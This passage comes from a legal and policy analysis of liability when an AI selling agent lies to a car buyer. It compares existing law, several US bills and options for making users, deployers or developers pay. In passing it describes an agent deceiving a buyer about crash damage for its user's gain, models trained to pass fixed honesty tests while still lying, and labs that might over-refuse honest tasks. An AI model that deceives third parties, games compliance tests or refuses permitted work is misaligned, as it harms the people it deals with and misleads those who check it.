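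Arlen and Reinier Kraakman later proposed combining strict liability with lower penalties for companies that monitor properly and report what they find. Making builders pay for missing records would also help. If courts presumed the worst when logs were missing, so that a builder without them also paid half of all losses, it would owe $250,000. Reviewing the messages would then be worthwhile if it cost less than $100,000.

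A rule that imposes liability only for intent gives a company the strongest incentive not to find out whether its agents commit fraud. If nobody at the company suspects anything, the company pays nothing for the 100 frauds and has no legal reason to buy the safeguard.

Users can exploit the same rule by giving vague instructions. In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reports to a machine by choosing a goal between accuracy and profit, they could profit from a lie without asking for one, and only 12% to 16% were honest.

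Under an intent-only rule, a seller who writes "tell buyers it has never been in a crash" could be convicted, while one who sets a slider to "best price" would probably be safe. Companies would therefore have a reason to offer the slider. The experiments suggest that an intent-only rule would miss many people who wanted to benefit from dishonesty. They don't show how many car sellers would use the slider dishonestly, because the participants knew that a false report would pay more and the stakes were small.

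The most effective prohibition the researchers tested was a specific one in the user's own request. A resale app could automatically add an instruction to each sale request telling the agent not to contradict the car's documents. But if the app's operator is never liable without intent, it has little reason to check whether the agent obeys.

### A defence for companies that comply

A compliance defence would protect a company that had met a published standard for honest agents. Builders would know in advance what they must do, and testing would protect them instead of only creating evidence against them. The defence resembles the English one of having reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

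How well the defence prevents fraud depends on the standard a company must meet to qualify. Suppose a company could qualify with a checklist that costs $20,000 and stops ten of the 100 frauds. It would buy the checklist if it otherwise expected to bear more than 4% of buyers' losses, and would then have no further reason to buy the $140,000 safeguard. The other 90 buyers would lose $450,000 and have no claim against the company.

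Fixed tests would also encourage what Hernandez Delgado calls performative compliance. A developer could train its model until it answered the standard's questions about crashed cars correctly but still lied about flood damage. Testers could change the scenarios without notice, examine samples of real messages after release, and count the honest sales the agent blocked.

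## Choosing a rule for the cases current law leaves open

Current law leaves a lawmaker with two problems. The first is that the buyer may not get his $5,000 back. He can claim it from the woman under the warranty, but that claim is worth nothing if she has spent the money and owns little else. His claims against the resale app's operator and the laboratory may fail because he has lost only money. The second problem is that if everyone was honest, nobody has committed fraud. Making a company pay the buyer wouldn't identify a criminal, and he would still need a refund if an executive were convicted.

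Suppose that the woman now has no money. A lawmaker could apply four tests to each proposed rule:

1. Does the buyer get his $5,000?
2. Does the person who pays or faces punishment deserve some blame?
3. Could that person have prevented the lie?
4. Could an ordinary user or a small developer bear the liability?

### Relying on existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws work better. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that holding creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety.

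Existing law is more flexible than it may look. As Jones Walker point out, the court in *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, let several claims proceed without deciding whether software can have intentions. Judges can extend old rules one case at a time, and a mistaken judgment is easier to correct than a mistaken statute.

But Bessent's statement doesn't describe the law that applies to this buyer. The economic loss rule would probably defeat a claim against the laboratory that created the model. Congress or the courts would have to change the law to make creators liable for losses like his.

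The administration has also proposed limits on developers' liability. In its March 2026 national framework for AI policy, it recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully, according to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026). The Fulcrum reports that the administration also warned Congress against open-ended liability rules that could lead to excessive lawsuits. It isn't clear how the first recommendation would apply to the car sale, because the woman made a lawful request and the app only told the agent to get a high price. If nobody misused the model, the recommendation would not protect the laboratory.

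The Institute for Law & AI gave the Senate a more cautious view of existing law a few years ago. It expected the law to work well in some respects, but warned that it might penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation. It also thought courts might respond slowly, because they can consider only the cases and facts before them. The settlement in *Garcia* illustrates the difficulty. Gabriel Weil has more recently made the same criticism, warning that nobody may be liable for some of what agents do.

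According to Stanciuc, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents and repair any harm. The instruction may influence a large laboratory, but it gives the buyer no right to compensation.

A lawmaker could also rely even less on lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that gives companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. Companies might then be more open about their agents' failures. But if the immunity covered both the laboratory and the app's operator, the buyer would bear the whole loss.

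### Two bills that don't reach the car sale

Two Senate bills deal specifically with AI agents, but neither would get the buyer his money.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the act would make operators and developers liable for "hacking incidents". *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the liability as both criminal and civil.

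The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

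None of this covers an agent that lies to a buyer. The selling agent had the woman's permission to read her email, and it did not break into anyone's computer. The buyer would get nothing under this bill, and prosecutors would have nobody to charge.

A lawmaker could apply the same developer rule to fraud. The buyer or a prosecutor would then have to prove that the laboratory should have known its model could deceive people, and that its safeguards were inadequate. The many published experiments would make the first point fairly easy to prove, so most cases would depend on the safeguards. The rule would allow the laboratory to be held responsible in some cases where nobody has committed wire fraud.

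But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and it is hard to justify sending an engineer to prison for carelessness that cost someone $5,000. Fining the company would be easier to defend. The English offence of failure to prevent fraud is a possible model, though lawmakers would have to drop its requirement that a person committed the underlying fraud.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the other bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), on 21 July 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill is mostly about competition and consumer choice. The June draft would let agents access a range of online platforms, let users switch agents freely, and give agents a duty of loyalty to their users, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026). It would also create a federal registry of trusted agents,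 according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

The bill also aims to make a user's authority limited, revocable and documented in records of what the user allowed. In court, the woman in the car sale could use these records to show that she had authorised only a sale, and the buyer could use them to trace the lie, but the court would still have to decide who pays him.

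The duty of loyalty is owed to the user, not to the people her agent deals with. The lie gained the woman $4,750, so an agent could have told it out of loyalty to her. Human agents don't have to break the law for their clients, and lawmakers could write the same limit into the duty for AI agents.

### Product liability under the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would help the buyer much more. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the buyer wouldn't need an exception to the economic loss rule.

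He could sue the laboratory in four ways:

| Claim | What he would have to prove, besides his loss |
|---|---|
| Careless design | The laboratory failed to take reasonable care, and usually that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk |
| Inadequate warning | The laboratory knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and a reasonable warning would have reduced it |
| Broken promise | The laboratory made a specific claim about its model, and the model didn't live up to it |
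| Dangerous defect | The model was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use, however careful the laboratory had been |

He would also have to show that the carelessness, broken promise or defect caused his loss. The bill would help a little by letting a court infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects. It also defines "design" to include unexpected behaviours, so the laboratory couldn't argue that lying was never part of the model's design.

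The claim for a broken promise may be the most useful. If the laboratory had advertised that its model never deceives third parties, the buyer could sue over that promise even if he had never read it, because the text doesn't require him to have relied on it. But this rule could encourage laboratories to publish fewer promises about honesty.

In a claim for a dangerous defect, a court might hesitate to call a model "unreasonably dangerous" for costing someone money, because the term usually describes products that injure people.

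More surprisingly, the bill could make the woman liable. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal use, which covers her, the app's operator and the dealer. Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it, and she did neither. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed.

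If the laboratory is a bankrupt start-up, a court could hold the woman liable in its place, although she didn't train or configure the agent. She could claim the money back from the laboratory, but it would have none. A court would probably prefer to make the app's operator pay, but the text doesn't require this. The drafters could solve this problem by limiting the rule to businesses.

The stand-in rule does settle who should pay in one difficult case, raised in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A business builds an agent on an open model, one that anyone can run, and the agent harms another company. Under the AI LEAD Act, the business would be liable in the model developer's place if the victim couldn't reach the developer.

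The app's operator might also count as a developer, because the bill defines an AI system to include an application and a developer to include anyone who designs one. That would be fair, since the operator wrote the agent's instructions, including the one to get the highest price. If a court treated the operator only as a deployer, the operator could pay nothing, because the court would have to dismiss the claim against it whenever the laboratory was in court and able to pay, unless the operator had modified or misused the model.

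The rules for dividing a loss are also unclear. If both companies contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable", but only for the *portion* it caused, which seems to contradict the term's usual meaning. If a court held the laboratory responsible for 30% and the operator was bankrupt, the buyer might recover the full $5,000 or only $1,500.

Several other provisions would help him:

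- A court could award attorney's fees, which makes a $5,000 claim worth a lawyer's time.
- Deceived buyers could sue together as a class.
- Terms of service that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which could include the $100 caps in some AI companies' terms.
- He would have four years to sue, starting when he discovered the lie and its cause or should have done so.

The bill would apply even to harm that happened before it became law. That would help people who have already lost money, but it can't make companies take more care over past sales. The bill would let individuals sue but doesn't mention companies, so a small business that bought a misdescribed van might have to rely on a government lawyer to bring the case.

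In the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin argues that letting victims sue will force companies to develop their products with safety in mind. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) replies that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. The critics have a point about the bill's scope, because its definition of AI covers much ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations, and its definition of harm covers any financial injury. People who lost money on a bad sales forecast might sue too, although they would still have to prove carelessness, a broken promise or a defect.

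### Liability despite reasonable care

On 7 October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc says it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

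The laboratory would then have to pay the buyer if he proved that its model had caused the kind of harm the law covers. He wouldn't need an expert to design a more honest model. Deceived buyers could recover even if the laboratory had trained the model carefully. At one lie in every 1,000 sales, the laboratory would pay an average of $5 per sale, which it could add to its prices.

Who gets compensated will depend heavily on how the law defines harm. If the final text followed older product liability law and excluded purely financial losses, the buyer would get nothing. If it included every financial loss, the laboratory might have to compensate people whom an agent had lawfully outbid. Lawmakers could avoid both results by covering losses from conduct, such as denying the crash, that would be unlawful if a human with the same information did it.

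A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would divide product liability according to each company's contribution to the harm. It would also cancel contracts that pass the liability of a "frontier" developer, one that trains the most advanced models, to other businesses. If the laboratory were a frontier developer responsible for $1,500 of the loss, it couldn't make the app's operator reimburse that amount. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, which is far more serious than the harm from a misdescribed car.

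### The user, the deployer or the developer

**The user.** A seller benefits from whatever her agent achieves in bargaining, and making her responsible for its lies would give her a reason to read its messages. It would also stop dishonest sellers from avoiding liability by giving vague instructions. Under Krook's proposal of strict liability for commonly known risks, the buyer would have to prove that the agent lied to him, that he lost money, and that ordinary people know such agents sometimes deceive. He wouldn't have to prove what the seller knew.

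Krook's analogy with dangerous animals may help the woman. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is liable even without knowing of any particular risk, while a dog's keeper is generally liable only if they knew of the characteristic that made the dog dangerous. An agent from a popular app is arguably more like a dog than a tiger, so the woman would be liable only if she knew that it tended to lie.

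The main weakness of Krook's proposal is that it does little to help the buyer if the woman can't pay. She already owes him $5,000 under the warranty, so strict liability would only give her a second reason to owe the same money. It would matter more to people who have no contract with the user, such as the software maintainer whom an autonomous agent attacked in a blog post.

The deployer, here the app's operator, chose the agent's instructions and tools and decided whether owners had to approve messages. It can also spread the cost of compensation across thousands of sales. A lawmaker could make any business that uses an AI agent to deal with the public responsible for the agent's statements as though an employee had made them. The buyer would have to prove that the agent had the invoice in its records when it denied the crash, but not what any person knew. The operator, or the dealer in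 the business variant, would pay him $5,000.

The operator can test the general model it bought, restrict what it writes about a car's history or choose another supplier, even if it can't retrain the model and small apps can't each afford to build a safeguard. A more serious problem is that the operator may go bankrupt, leaving the buyer without compensation. California already requires most car dealers to post a $50,000 bond that can compensate customers they defraud. A bond of that size for selling apps would cover ten buyers who each lost $5,000, so an app with many customers would need a larger one.

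The developer can make the model more honest in every app at once. It probably has the most money, and it may have internal test results that nobody else has seen. If it were liable for the model's deception, it couldn't leave the problem to hundreds of businesses that know less about the model.

But the laboratory never saw the car, the invoice or the app's instructions. If the laboratory paid the whole loss, an operator that told its agent to keep buyers positive about a car's condition would have no financial reason to change that instruction. The laboratory might also protect itself by training a model that refuses too many honest tasks. One answer is to make the laboratory compensate the buyer first, then let it recover the operator's share. The laboratory, not the buyer, would then bear the risk that the operator is bankrupt.

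Not every developer is a large company, though. The AI LEAD Act sets no minimum developer size, so it could apply to a student who publishes a small model for free. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill avoids this problem by covering only frontier developers.

### How the options compare

The table assumes that the woman has no money. It includes the Hawley–Murphy rule only in a hypothetical version that covers fraud, and leaves out Warner's bill because it doesn't allocate this loss.

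| Option | Does the buyer get paid? | Is blame tied to fault? | Can the liable party prevent the lie? | Can small developers and users bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Perhaps, if the operator was careless | Yes, except under the warranty | Yes, if it is the operator | Mostly |
| Strict liability for users | No | No | Only by reading messages or choosing another agent | No |
| Employer-style liability for deployers | Yes, if the operator is solvent or bonded | No | Largely | Users can; small apps need insurance |
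| AI LEAD Act | Yes, if he proves his claim against the laboratory | Partly | Yes, except when a user stands in | Not always |
| CLAIM Act draft | Probably, if "harm" includes lost money | No | Largely | Small developers may struggle |
| Hawley–Murphy rule extended to fraud | Yes, if safeguards were inadequate | Yes | Yes | A prison sentence would be harsh |
| Immunity for audited companies | No | No | Nobody is liable | Yes |

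No option does well on all four tests, partly because the first two conflict. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent still lied, either the buyer bears the loss or someone who did nothing wrong has to pay. It seems reasonable for compensation to come from someone who profits from many sales and can insure against the occasional lie. Criminal punishment needs a better justification than the ability to pay, so a lawmaker could reasonably use strict liability in civil cases and still require fault for a crime.

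The options also differ in how much they depend on the buyer discovering the lie. Every rule that relies on private claims fails if he never finds out about the crash. A bond or an insurance policy has the same problem unless someone also checks the agent's messages. The records in Warner's bill could therefore make one of the compensation rules more effective, although they wouldn't compensate anyone by themselves.

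### Prospects in Congress

None of the four bills had become law by early December 2026. The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, to its Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, according to BillTrack50, and it hasn't passed. But its ideas also appear in a broader draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office. That draft's section on AI products has almost the same headings, including the rule that makes a deployer stand in for a developer.

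Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, and Hawley and Murphy have put forward their own bill. Trahan's CLAIM Act is still a discussion draft. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and could then fix problems such as the AI LEAD Act's definition of a deployer.

The next Congress may be more receptive. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November and are preparing legislation on company liability. There is some Republican support too, although Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new AI rules as at odds with much of his party and the White House. In September, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms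 to mitigate known major risks* (2026), Senate negotiators were also discussing a bill to make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products.

President Trump could veto any of these bills, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. States can act in the meantime, as California did with AB 316. But neither that law nor the EU's new product liability directive gives the buyer a new claim. A state legislature that wanted to help the buyer could create a claim for purely financial losses caused by an AI agent's false statements. It could allow that claim only against businesses, so that a private seller would owe no more than she already does under the warranty.
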